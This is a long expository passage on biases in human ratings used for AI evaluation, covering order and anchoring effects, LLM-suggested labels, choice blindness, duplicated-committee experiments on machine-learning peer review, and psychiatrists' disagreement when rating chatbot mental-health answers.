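A physician starting on a batch of chatbot answers may be in a similar position. If the first answer is excellent, the physician may give it 4 out of 5 in case a better one comes along. Wang and Pananjady expect the effect to be weaker in experts because experts already have a sense of the range of quality, but did not test this. Experts' expectations can also be out of date, so a physician who is used to an older chatbot's answers may be too generous at the start of a batch from a newer one.

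Performance order does seem to affect expert judges in sport. Wang and Pananjady cite research on figure skating in which performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2 percent on average.

### When earlier items move the scale

In another of Wang and Pananjady's experiments, half of the 50 crowdworkers first saw five small circles and the other half saw five large ones. Both groups then saw the same five large circles. The workers who had started with small circles rated these 8.99 out of 10 on average, while the others rated them 6.78.

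Accurate ratings would have produced much of this difference, because the task was to rank each circle within its set and the two groups saw different sets. A perfect rater would have averaged 8 in the first group and 5.5 in the second. The second group gives better evidence of an order effect, because it saw the same five large circles twice. Its workers scored them 7.94 on average the first time and 6.78 the second, although the right answers had not changed.

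Judging answers by comparison is reasonable if a developer wants to know which ones are in the top tenth, but it is a mistake if the question is whether an answer is safe, because a dangerous answer does not become safer when it follows a worse one.

A third experiment shows that an unlucky order can badly distort scores. Fifty crowdworkers saw the smallest of five circles, then the three largest in order of increasing size, and finally the second smallest. The last circle was larger than the first, but only 10 of the 50 gave it a higher score. Another 50 workers saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, and 49 of them gave the larger of the two a higher score.

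Forgetting explains only part of this. When Wang and Pananjady asked the first group which of the two circles was larger, 25 remembered correctly, but 16 of them had still given the smaller circle the higher score. They had scored the first circle before they knew how large the others would be. After three large circles, the last one seemed small, and they could no longer lower the first score.

### A correction for order

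Wang and Pananjady also use their model to infer a ranking from scores. For each score, their method finds the rank among the items seen so far that would best explain it, then inserts the item at that rank. The table shows this method applied to the unlucky sequence, using the scores the model predicts.

| Position | Circle | Predicted score | Rank that best explains the score |
|---|---|---|---|
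| 1 | Smallest | 0.50 | 1st of 1 |
| 2 | Third smallest | 0.67 | 2nd of 2 |
| 3 | Second largest | 0.75 | 3rd of 3 |
| 4 | Largest | 0.80 | 4th of 4 |
| 5 | Second smallest | 0.33 | 2nd of 5 |

Sorting by the raw scores would put the last circle at the bottom. Under the correction, a score of 0.33 in fifth position corresponds to second from the bottom, so the last circle goes just above the first, which gives the correct ranking. If the model is correct and the scores contain no noise, the method always recovers the true ranking. With noise, its expected error grows in proportion to the noise, and Wang and Pananjady prove that no other method can improve on that rate.

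On the workers' real scores, the correction did worse in the most important case, when all 120 orders were equally common. Ranking circles by their raw scores worked well there, and the correction often over-corrected. It helped with the two sequences in the third experiment, but Wang and Pananjady had designed that experiment to provoke errors.

The method also has a version for raters who already know something about the range. It treats prior knowledge as n₀ imaginary items that the rater saw before starting, so the score becomes r ÷ (n₀ + t + 1). The larger n₀ is, the more closely the corrected ranking follows the raw scores. In the experiment with ten circles, the correction beat the raw scores when n₀ was 5 or 10, but not when it was 0.

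Nobody knows the right value of n₀ for a physician rating chatbot answers, and a value chosen to fit one set of ratings may fail on the next. Wang and Pananjady suggest using their method to flag cases for a second look, not to replace the original scores. For most AI evaluations, it would be simpler to show raters some poor, average and excellent answers before they begin, and to give each rater the answers in a different random order. The examples should reduce the early bunching, and the random orders keep it from harming the same system every time.

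### Longer runs of the same label

The circle experiments lasted a few minutes, but many annotation projects run for weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. All three were native speakers studying African languages. They worked in batches, marking each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

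As the project went on, the students more often gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Agreement between the students also fell, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot" labelling, in which people repeat a label without thinking.

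Run length is weak evidence for this because it also depends on how common each label is. If tweets arrive in no particular order and an annotator judges each one separately, the average run length is approximately

1 ÷ (1 − the sum of the squared label shares).

The final dataset is about 43 percent neutral, 42 percent negative and 15 percent positive, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. An annotator who called 57 percent of tweets neutral, 33 percent negative and 10 percent positive would average 1.8 without labelling inattentively. Later batches may have contained more neutral tweets, or the students may have changed where they drew the line between neutral and negative, which was where they disagreed most. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch and remeasuring the runs would show how much of the increase comes from the mix of labels.

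Abdulmumin and colleagues found a much stronger pattern in the timestamps. When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, kappa was 0.98. When their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. But the students worked further apart in time in the later batches, so the effect of the time gap is hard to separate from fatigue, exam pressure and anything else that changed during the project. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting together, and timestamps cannot show whether they talked. Working speed did not predict agreement.

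If the longer runs do reflect autopilot, they are the opposite of the pattern among the asylum judges and loan officers, who tended to alternate. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) described something closer to alternation. Annotators rated how subjective Estonian texts were from 0 to 100, and this one said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next text as more objective. This is one person's guess about their own behaviour, but it fits the circle experiments, in which large circles made the next one seem smaller.

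Depending on the task, an earlier verdict could make a rater more or less likely to give the same verdict again, so these findings do not support a single correction for every session. A researcher who wants to correct for sequence effects should first measure their direction in the ratings at hand.

### Suggestions from a language model

Many projects now have a language model label items first and then ask people to check the labels. This could save time, but it also risks anchoring people on the model's labels.

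Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The workers read quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston and marked the themes in each quote, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

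Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, or a list labelled as coming from AI. Another group saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the form. Each worker took part in only one condition, so none of them could compare labelling with and without help.

The suggestions did not make the workers faster. On the New York quotes, workers without suggestions averaged 54 seconds per quote, while those with suggestions spent between 66 and 91 seconds. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time. The assisted workers felt more confident in their answers on these quotes and said they understood the task better. They were no better or worse at a few simple check questions, which workers across all conditions failed 11.6 percent of the time.

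The workers' labels moved strongly towards the model's. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels to grade the model, its measured performance rose significantly, even though the model's labels had not changed.

A small example shows how this happens. Researchers often grade labelling with F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct labels that the model found:

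F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a model marks 40 quotes as being about housing. Workers who haven't seen the model's list also mark 40, and 20 quotes are on both lists. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5. Now suppose the workers see the model's list first. They accept ten quotes from it that they would have left out, and drop ten of their own that aren't on it. The two lists now share 30 quotes, and F1 rises to 0.75.

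Some of the workers' changes may have been improvements. A suggestion can point out a theme that someone missed, and the workers had shown only low to medium agreement on the themes before the experiment. Schroeder and colleagues had no outside answer key, so they could not tell how often suggestions corrected workers and how often they misled them. The resulting labels are still a poor way to grade the model that made the suggestions, because the model influenced them.

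If five workers see the same model suggestion and all follow it, they agree perfectly, but the suggestion has turned some of the noise between them into a shared bias. Agreement statistics might make this look like progress. It is safer to collect some labels before anyone sees the model's suggestions and use only those for grading. The suggestions can still help with labeling the rest of the dataset.

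### Suggestions from other people

Koo and colleagues tested a cruder kind of suggestion. They showed 75 crowdworkers pairs of answers with a made-up note, such as a claim that 85 percent of people believed System A was better. Each worker saw 15 pairs twice, once with the note favouring one answer and once with it favouring the other. On 47 percent of the pairs, workers followed the note both times.

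In a similar experiment, the note gave irrelevant information, such as that System B liked to eat apples and oranges. On 35 percent of pairs, workers chose the answer named in the note both times.

Noise is unlikely to explain these two results, though it could explain the order result in the same study. Suppose a worker ignores the note and chooses the first answer with probability q each time. To follow the note both times by accident, the worker has to choose the first answer once and the second answer once, in the order that matches the notes. The probability of this is q(1 − q), which is at most 25 percent. With 75 workers and 15 pairs each, rates of 35 and 47 percent are well above that limit.

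Following the majority can be rational. If 85 percent of people really preferred an answer, that would be some evidence in its favour, and the workers had no reason to know that the figure was false. Being swayed by the fruit note is harder to defend, though some workers may have taken any note as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Whether or not the influence is rational, a panel whose members can see each other's votes provides less information than one whose members vote separately. For example, unsafe verdicts from three physicians working independently are stronger evidence than the same verdicts from a panel in which two of the physicians had seen the first one's verdict.

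It is uncertain whether physicians would follow such notes as often as crowdworkers did. Professional knowledge should help them resist when the right answer is clear, but experts also judge many borderline cases, where another opinion can influence them more. Anchoring trials on researchers who review papers test more directly whether experts are swayed.

### Swapped choices

In another kind of experiment, someone chooses answer A over answer B, and the experimenter then secretly presents B as the one they chose. Psychologists call the failure to notice this swap "choice blindness".

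In March 2026, Wu reported an experiment in which 50 participants failed to notice 91 percent of 200 swaps. If the swaps were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 86 to 94 percent. It is probably wider, because there were four swaps per participant and some people are more observant than others.

Participants who did not report a swap may still have had real preferences. To report a swap, a person has to remember which answer they chose, notice that the other has replaced it, and be willing to say so. Someone who forgets the wording of two similar answers may miss the swap and still choose their original answer again the next day. Others may suspect a mistake but assume that they clicked the wrong button.

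A person could even have no preference and still notice every swap, if they picked answers by tossing a coin and had an excellent memory. Noticing swaps depends largely on memory and attention, whereas a preference is stable if the person would make the same choice again.

The Estonian project shows that people can partly reproduce scores they don't remember giving. Two of Gailit and colleagues' annotators rated 250 texts again after four months. Both recognised some of the texts, but neither remembered their original scores. Their new scores still correlated with their old ones, at 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. These moderate correlations probably understate the annotators' consistency on ordinary texts, because Gailit and colleagues had mostly chosen texts on which the original scores differed sharply.

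A better test of whether preferences are stable would be to show participants the same pairs again some weeks later, in both orders and without any swaps. If participants who first chose A chose it again 80 percent of the time, their preferences would be fairly stable even if they had missed nearly every swap. If some pairs had been swapped in the first session, and people who had explained why B was "their" choice later chose B more often than people who had seen no swap, the unnoticed swap would have changed their preference.

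Wu also tested fifteen automated judges. A language model that keeps no record between runs can detect a swap only if its input includes its earlier verdict, which it can then compare with the swapped one. Either way, the result doesn't show whether the judge would choose the same answer in a fresh run. Repeat runs can measure that directly.

Because raters can fail to notice when their choices have been swapped, asking them to review their choices may not reveal a software fault that records the wrong answer as the preferred one. Repeating some comparisons without telling raters is a better check, because a fault that affects only some of the records will produce contradictions.

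Wu's tests of corrupted training labels concern what happens when wrong choices reach a model. Suppose a share q of raters prefers A, and a fault reverses a share c of all labels at random. The share of labels favouring A is then

0.5 + (q − 0.5)(1 − 2c).

If 70 percent of raters prefer A and the fault reverses a quarter of the labels, 60 percent of the labels still favour A, but its lead over an even split is halved. Many reward models, including some that Wang and colleagues trained, learn from the difference between the two answers' scores. In the standard version, the score difference that best fits the labels is the natural logarithm of the odds that a label favours A, which falls from 0.85 to 0.41. Checking only whether the model ranks A above B would not reveal that it has learned a much weaker preference.

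Random faults of this kind can make B the winner only if they reverse more than half of the labels. Errors that all go in one direction can do so with far fewer reversals. If a suggestion persuades 30 percent of the people who prefer A to choose B, and nobody switches the other way, A's share falls from 70 to 49 percent and the model learns to rank B above A.

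## Experiments on machine-learning researchers as peer reviewers

Most of the evidence so far on order and suggestions comes from crowdworkers. Peer review at machine-learning conferences provides evidence on experts, since the reviewers are machine-learning researchers. Their verdicts have real consequences, and organisers sometimes randomise part of the process. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the field's largest conferences, each receive thousands of papers a year. Several reviewers score each paper, and an area chair oversees the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper.

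These experts judge papers, not AI systems. Reviewers decide whether an experiment supports a claim about a model, which is close to evaluating AI. But they also judge whether an idea is new or important, which a physician checking a chatbot's answer for a wrong dose doesn't have to do. Applying these results to ratings of AI answers is therefore an inference.

### Two committees for the same paper

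Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but split the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each committee assigned every paper an area chair and at least three reviewers. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not. Each paper's authors replied separately to the two sets of reviews, and the conference accepted the paper if either committee wanted it.

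NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They chose 10 percent of submissions at random, assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people at random between two copies of the paper. This time, nobody on either committee knew about the duplication. The results cover the 882 duplicated papers still under review when authors received their first reviews.

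| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same submissions, and each rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. This figure is imprecise because few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38 and 64 percent of the papers accepted by the first. The 2021 experiment was five times as large and gave nearly the same result.

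Beygelzimer and colleagues give the 2014 sample as 166 papers in one place and 116 in another. The four groups in Cortes and Lawrence's results add up to 166, so 116 is almost certainly a misprint. The sample started with 170 papers, but four did not complete the review process.

The small drop in disagreement between 2014 and 2021 is not evidence that reviewing improved. The 2021 total includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6 percent.

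Some authors put more effort into defending whichever copy of their paper had better scores, and for 50 papers they replied only to that copy's reviews. This could also have made the committees disagree more than they would in normal reviewing, though only two of the 50 papers were eventually accepted.

### What chance alone would produce

If both committees accepted a share a of papers at random, they would disagree on 2a(1 − a) of all papers, and the second committee would reject 1 − a of the papers the first accepted. In 2021, the average acceptance rate for the duplicated papers was 22.7 percent, so random committees would disagree on 35.1 percent of papers and reverse 77.3 percent of acceptances. The real committees did better on both measures but were still closer to random than to perfect agreement.

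Kappa puts both figures on the same scale. It was 0.33 in 2014 and 0.345 in 2021. If both committees accept papers at the same rate, then

share of acceptances reversed = (1 − a)(1 − kappa).

For 2021, this gives 0.773 × 0.655, or 50.6 percent. A low acceptance rate inflates this figure. With the same kappa, 33 percent of acceptances would be reversed at a conference that accepted half its papers, and 59 percent at one that accepted a tenth. A low acceptance rate has the opposite effect on the share of rejections reversed, which is a(1 − kappa), or 14.9 percent in 2021. It is therefore wrong to conclude from these experiments that half of all decisions are random.

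In practice, kappa also changes with the acceptance rate. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs which decisions could easily move up or down, so they could estimate the results of a stricter or more generous conference.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Acceptances reversed | Reversed by chance | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or "spotlights" | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 8% |
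| All accepted papers except the weakest posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus the strongest rejected papers | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 35% |

The committees agreed least on the best papers. One chose 29 for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Accepting more papers lowered the share of reversals without improving on chance. Experts asked by a developer to pick the best few of many good answers could agree similarly poorly, even if they reliably recognise bad answers.

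Many disagreements were also less serious than a split verdict suggests. Disagreement falls from 23 to 16 percent if a weak acceptance by one committee counts as consistent with a rejection by the other, and if a rejection that was a strong candidate for promotion counts as consistent with an ordinary acceptance. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the committees each other's reviews, 48 percent of the responses from area chairs and their supervisors described the paper as borderline, 45 percent supported the decision of the respondent's own committee, and 7 percent preferred the other committee's decision. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

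The two committees agreed even less about ethics concerns. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Over all 882 papers, this gives a kappa of about 0.11. People looking for rare harmful outputs from an AI system may disagree in a similar way, because they also have to decide what is worrying enough to report.

### Where the disagreement comes from

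Cortes and Lawrence divide each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = paper quality + reviewer severity + this reviewer's opinion of this paper.

"Quality" here means whatever a paper's reviewers agree on, which may not be its true merit. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for reviewer severity and 1.27 for individual opinion. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would therefore remove only about 9 percent of the variance, and half of the rest comes from opinions particular to one reviewer.

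The agreement between committees suggests that individual opinion matters even more. If a single score is half quality and half opinion, averages of three reviewers' scores from separate committees should correlate at about 0.75. In 2014 they correlated at 0.55, which implies a correlation of only about 0.29 between single reviewers on separate committees. One likely reason for the difference is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and their scores converge, so the model's estimate of quality includes some of their shared opinion.

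In 2021, the committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion did little to bring separate committees closer together. Similarly, an earlier study of physicians reviewing the quality of hospital care, cited in the paper on the ICML trial below, found that discussion made the two physicians in a pair agree more with each other but not with physicians in other pairs.

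Lack of time or knowledge cannot explain all of this disagreement. In a 2021 survey of NeurIPS authors, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, even though they knew the papers better than any reviewer could.

Agreement alone cannot show that reviewers were right, so Cortes and Lawrence checked review scores against citation counts seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, scores did not predict citations; the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

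Citations are a flawed measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which lowers the correlation. Still, the results fit Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Hodgson's wine judges were similarly more consistent about wines they disliked.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Duplicating hundreds of reviews takes a lot of work, so newer studies mostly estimate consistency from ordinary review records. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses 134,912 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate each paper's quality and the amount of reviewer noise. It then simulates two new sets of scores for each paper and applies a decision rule based on past acceptances to each set. The two decisions differ 20 to 25 percent of the time, close to the rate in the NeurIPS experiments.

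Huang also tested the method against the 2021 experiment. With four reviewers per paper, the usual number that year, the method predicted 21.9 percent disagreement, while the observed rate was 26.6 percent among papers that received a decision. Adding some randomness to the final decision raised the prediction to 25.7 percent. The original method probably underestimates disagreement because the public scores date from after the discussion. Huang also found no reliable trend over the nine years. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who describes the main figures as exploratory, so it is best read as supporting the experiments, not replacing them.

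*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives a different measure, based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61.0 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. If scores follow a bell curve and ties are rare, two reviewers whose scores correlate at r should agree on a share

0.5 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

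of pairs. Agreement of 61 percent then implies a correlation of about 0.34, not far from the 0.29 implied by the 2014 experiment.

Reviewers agreed even less at the 2023 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, where authors reviewed one another's short abstracts. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.16 between two reviewers' scores for the same abstract. This figure may not apply to machine learning, because the conference is in a neighbouring field and abstracts give reviewers less information than full papers.

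*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025 consistently received both high and low scores. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any four noisy scores will have a gap between the highest and lowest. The correlations above are more informative because they compare disagreement about the same paper with differences between papers.

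### The same score in different research areas

A score of 5 may also mean different things in different parts of the field. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (July 2026) grouped 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026 by topic and compared acceptance rates for papers with nearly the same average score.

Topic helped predict acceptance even after Xu and colleagues accounted for score and year (p = 0.018 in an analysis that allowed for papers with several topics). Among papers scoring about 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6 percent, and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6 percent. This is the largest difference they report, and they caution that it is not typical. Across all pairs of topics at the same score in 2026, the median gap in acceptance rates was 6.18 percentage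 points.

Chance probably accounts for part of these gaps. The extreme groups had about 80 papers per topic. If 55 topics of that size all had a true acceptance rate of 30 percent, the top five and bottom five would differ by roughly 18 points, and the median gap between two topics would be about 5 points. The observed 46-point gap is much too large to be due to chance alone, but the 6.18-point median may be mostly sampling error if the 2026 topics were of similar size. Combining six years could also widen the largest gap, because the score needed for acceptance changed over time and some topics are newer than others.

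The study doesn't show that any area was treated unfairly. Reviewers in one area may score more harshly, and area chairs may correctly adjust for this. Area chairs may also see strengths in the written reviews that the scores don't reflect. Xu and colleagues found no sign that reviewers' confidence in their own expertise explained the differences, but confidence is a rough measure of expertise. Their narrower conclusion, that a shared scale does not make scores from different groups comparable, seems sound.

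This is relevant to AI evaluation whenever one group of experts rates medical answers and another rates legal answers. If the physicians average 4.1 and the lawyers 3.6, the system may be better at medicine, or the lawyers may be stricter. Having some people rate both kinds of answer, where they have the expertise, would help separate these explanations. Xu and colleagues suggest shared papers and overlapping reviewers for the same reason. (They also discuss adjusting scores with authors' rankings of their own papers.)

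### Citations and reading order

*Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022) concludes that reviewers at ICML 2020 and EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation, were biased towards papers that cited their work. At EC, a citation raised a reviewer's score by an estimated 0.23 points on a five-point scale. An extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11 percent on average, so a citation would move it up by perhaps 2 or 3 percent. This evidence is less secure than a randomized experiment because authors choose whom to cite, and papers that cite a reviewer may suit that reviewer's interests in other ways.

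None of the studies in this section randomized the order in which a reviewer read papers, so they do not test whether a good paper is scored lower when it follows an excellent one. The studies of loan officers and asylum judges give reason to suspect that it is. The nearest experimental evidence concerns how people choose papers to review, not how they score them. In *Mitigating Skewed Bidding for Conference Paper Assignment* (2023), people more often chose papers near the top of a list, which the paper reports is consistent with data from real conferences.

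*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* finds that score distributions are similar regardless of the order in which a paper's reviews arrived. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the 2014 deadline were shorter, more generous and slightly less confident. Late reviewers may differ from punctual ones, so neither finding is strong evidence of how one reviewer's judgment changes from paper to paper.

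It would be fairly easy to test whether reading order affects scores. A conference could release each reviewer's papers one at a time, in random order, and collect a score for each before releasing the next. Most reviewers in 2014 had only four papers, so the test would need many reviewers, but large conferences have thousands.

### Do reviewers cling to their first score?

After the first reviews, authors can reply and reviewers can change their scores, but reviewers often don't. They may anchor on their first score and adjust it too little, or the replies may not be convincing. To separate these explanations, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues ran a randomized trial with a paper they had written for the purpose (*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, 2023).

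One experiment involved 108 researchers who had or were studying for a PhD and had recently published in a computing field. Each reviewed the same paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products online. Half saw an animated chart in which the tool raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The others saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the rating rose only to 2.23. After this second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and invited them to revise their scores.

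The frozen chart was a clever choice of fault because nobody could blame the authors for it, whereas a reviewer might reasonably penalise them for a mistake even after they corrected it. Without anchoring, the revised scores should therefore match those of reviewers who saw the working chart from the start.

| Score | Frozen chart, before correction | Frozen chart, after correction | Working chart |
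|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores were close to those of the comparison group, and Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen score from the working-chart group is higher than one from the frozen-chart group, counting ties as half. For revised overall scores it was 0.50, the value expected if the groups did not differ, with a 95 percent interval of 0.40 to 0.61.

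That interval is wide enough to include 0.59, the value before the correction, so reviewers in general may not adjust their overall scores at all. For the evaluation score, the measure fell from 0.64 to 0.49, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.59, which excludes 0.64. Complete anchoring therefore looks unlikely for that score, but reviewers could still have made only half the adjustment they should have.

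Overall scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected. With 54 people in each group and the observed variances, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 points, while the frozen chart had initially lowered the average score by only 0.5 points. Liu and colleagues had planned to detect a gap of 0.25 points, but a standard calculation suggests that even with the variance they expected, the smallest gap they could reliably detect was about 0.6 points.

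Only 15 of the 54 people in the frozen-chart group changed their overall score. Scores were whole numbers and the average gap was half a point, so many people had no reason to change theirs. Counting unchanged scores at a real conference as anchoring could therefore overstate how common it is.

The trial also left out pressures that could make real reviewers more stubborn, such as having colleagues watch them change their minds. It tested the influence of a reviewer's own score, whereas the crowdworkers in the labelling experiments saw someone else's suggestion. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47 percent of expert reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues, though some of those changes may have been reasonable.

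### Does the first speaker sway the discussion?

Reviewers discuss papers after submitting their scores. If the first person to speak has too much influence, whether a paper is accepted could depend on whether a supporter or a critic spoke first. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020), Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested this at ICML 2020 with real decisions on 1,544 papers. They selected papers that looked borderline and had both supporters and critics among their reviewers, because herding should matter most for those papers.

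For 755 randomly chosen papers, the experimenters asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. If they had asked only one reviewer, any effect might have come from that person taking part at all, rather than from the order of discussion. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the experiment.

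Many reviewers ignored the request to start the discussion, but the most positive reviewer still started 53 percent of discussions in the group where supporters were asked to start, compared with 9 percent in the group where critics were asked. If reviewers herded toward the opinion that opened the discussion, the first group should have had the higher acceptance rate. The conference accepted 21 percent of papers in the first group and 25 percent in the second. The difference of −4 percentage points has a 95 percent interval of −8 to +1, so the trial found no evidence of herding.

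This null result is more informative than the one for anchoring. A trial of this size had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points, and the interval excludes herding of more than about 1 point. The requests raised the share of discussions started by the most positive reviewer by only 44 points, so an overall effect of 1 point could correspond to about 2 points (1 ÷ 0.44) in the discussions where they changed who spoke first. A moderate effect in the other direction is still possible. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that a critic who softens during the discussion might signal that the paper deserves a chance, but they found no significant evidence for this either.

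The reviewers influenced one another. Critics who started a discussion raised their scores by 0.20 points on average, and supporters who started one lowered theirs by 0.10. Scores moved towards the middle in both groups, while the average score for each paper hardly changed. Having to submit a score before the discussion may have protected reviewers from simply following the first speaker. Physicians who discuss a chatbot's answer before recording their own ratings would lack this protection, so the ICML result may not apply to them.

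At ICML, having a supporter rather than a critic open the discussion of borderline papers probably led to at most about one more acceptance per 100 papers. At NeurIPS, replacing the whole committee changed the decision on 23 of every 100 papers. The conferences and samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that who reviews a paper matters much more than who speaks first. The anchoring trial was too small to support a similar comparison.

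## Expert ratings of AI answers, code and benchmarks in practice

Psychiatrists, counsellors, biomedical researchers and software maintainers also rate what AI systems produce. Most studies record their ratings without planting suggestions or varying other details that should not affect them, so the studies show how much experts disagree but rarely why.

### Psychiatrists rating mental-health answers

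In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to judge how chatbots answer people in distress. The researchers wrote 90 messages covering ten kinds of risk, from suicidal thoughts to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, producing 360 answers.

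The psychiatrists had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience. They spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, then rated every answer alone, without knowing which model wrote it. On all eight scales, 5 is the best score, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm.

| Scale | ICC for one rater | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
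|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

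Under a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all eight scales are well below that. Most averages are close to 4, so the ICCs may be low partly because the answers were similar in quality.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the psychiatrists' three scores for each answer were from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44 points, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67. This distance averaged 0.60 for answers about suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. According to the paper's summary, suicide and self-harm caused more disagreement than any other topic, but in its detailed results, hallucinations tied with suicide at 0.60.

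The difference between the suicide and ADHD topics has a 95 percent interval of 0.02 to 0.26 points. With ten topics and only 36 answers on each, some of the differences between topics are probably due to chance. Even so, the psychiatrists showed no sign of agreeing more on topics where a bad answer could be fatal.

### Different principles or noise?

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because they judged the answers by different principles. The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the rating. Rater A said they first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, because a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only when an answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional.

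If raters disagree because they hold different, settled clinical philosophies, averaging their scores creates a view that none of them holds. Suppose Rater A gives an answer 4 for boundaries because it recommends seeing a doctor, and Rater C gives it 2 because it has no disclaimer. The average is 3, which on the rubric means a partial disclaimer, but neither rater saw one.

The boundaries scale best supports this argument. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, which is far too regular to reflect a passing mood. If each psychiatrist had given every answer their own average score, the three scores would have lain 0.69 points from their mean. The actual figure, averaged over the four models, was 0.77, so consistent differences between the psychiatrists' average scores are enough to produce most of it.

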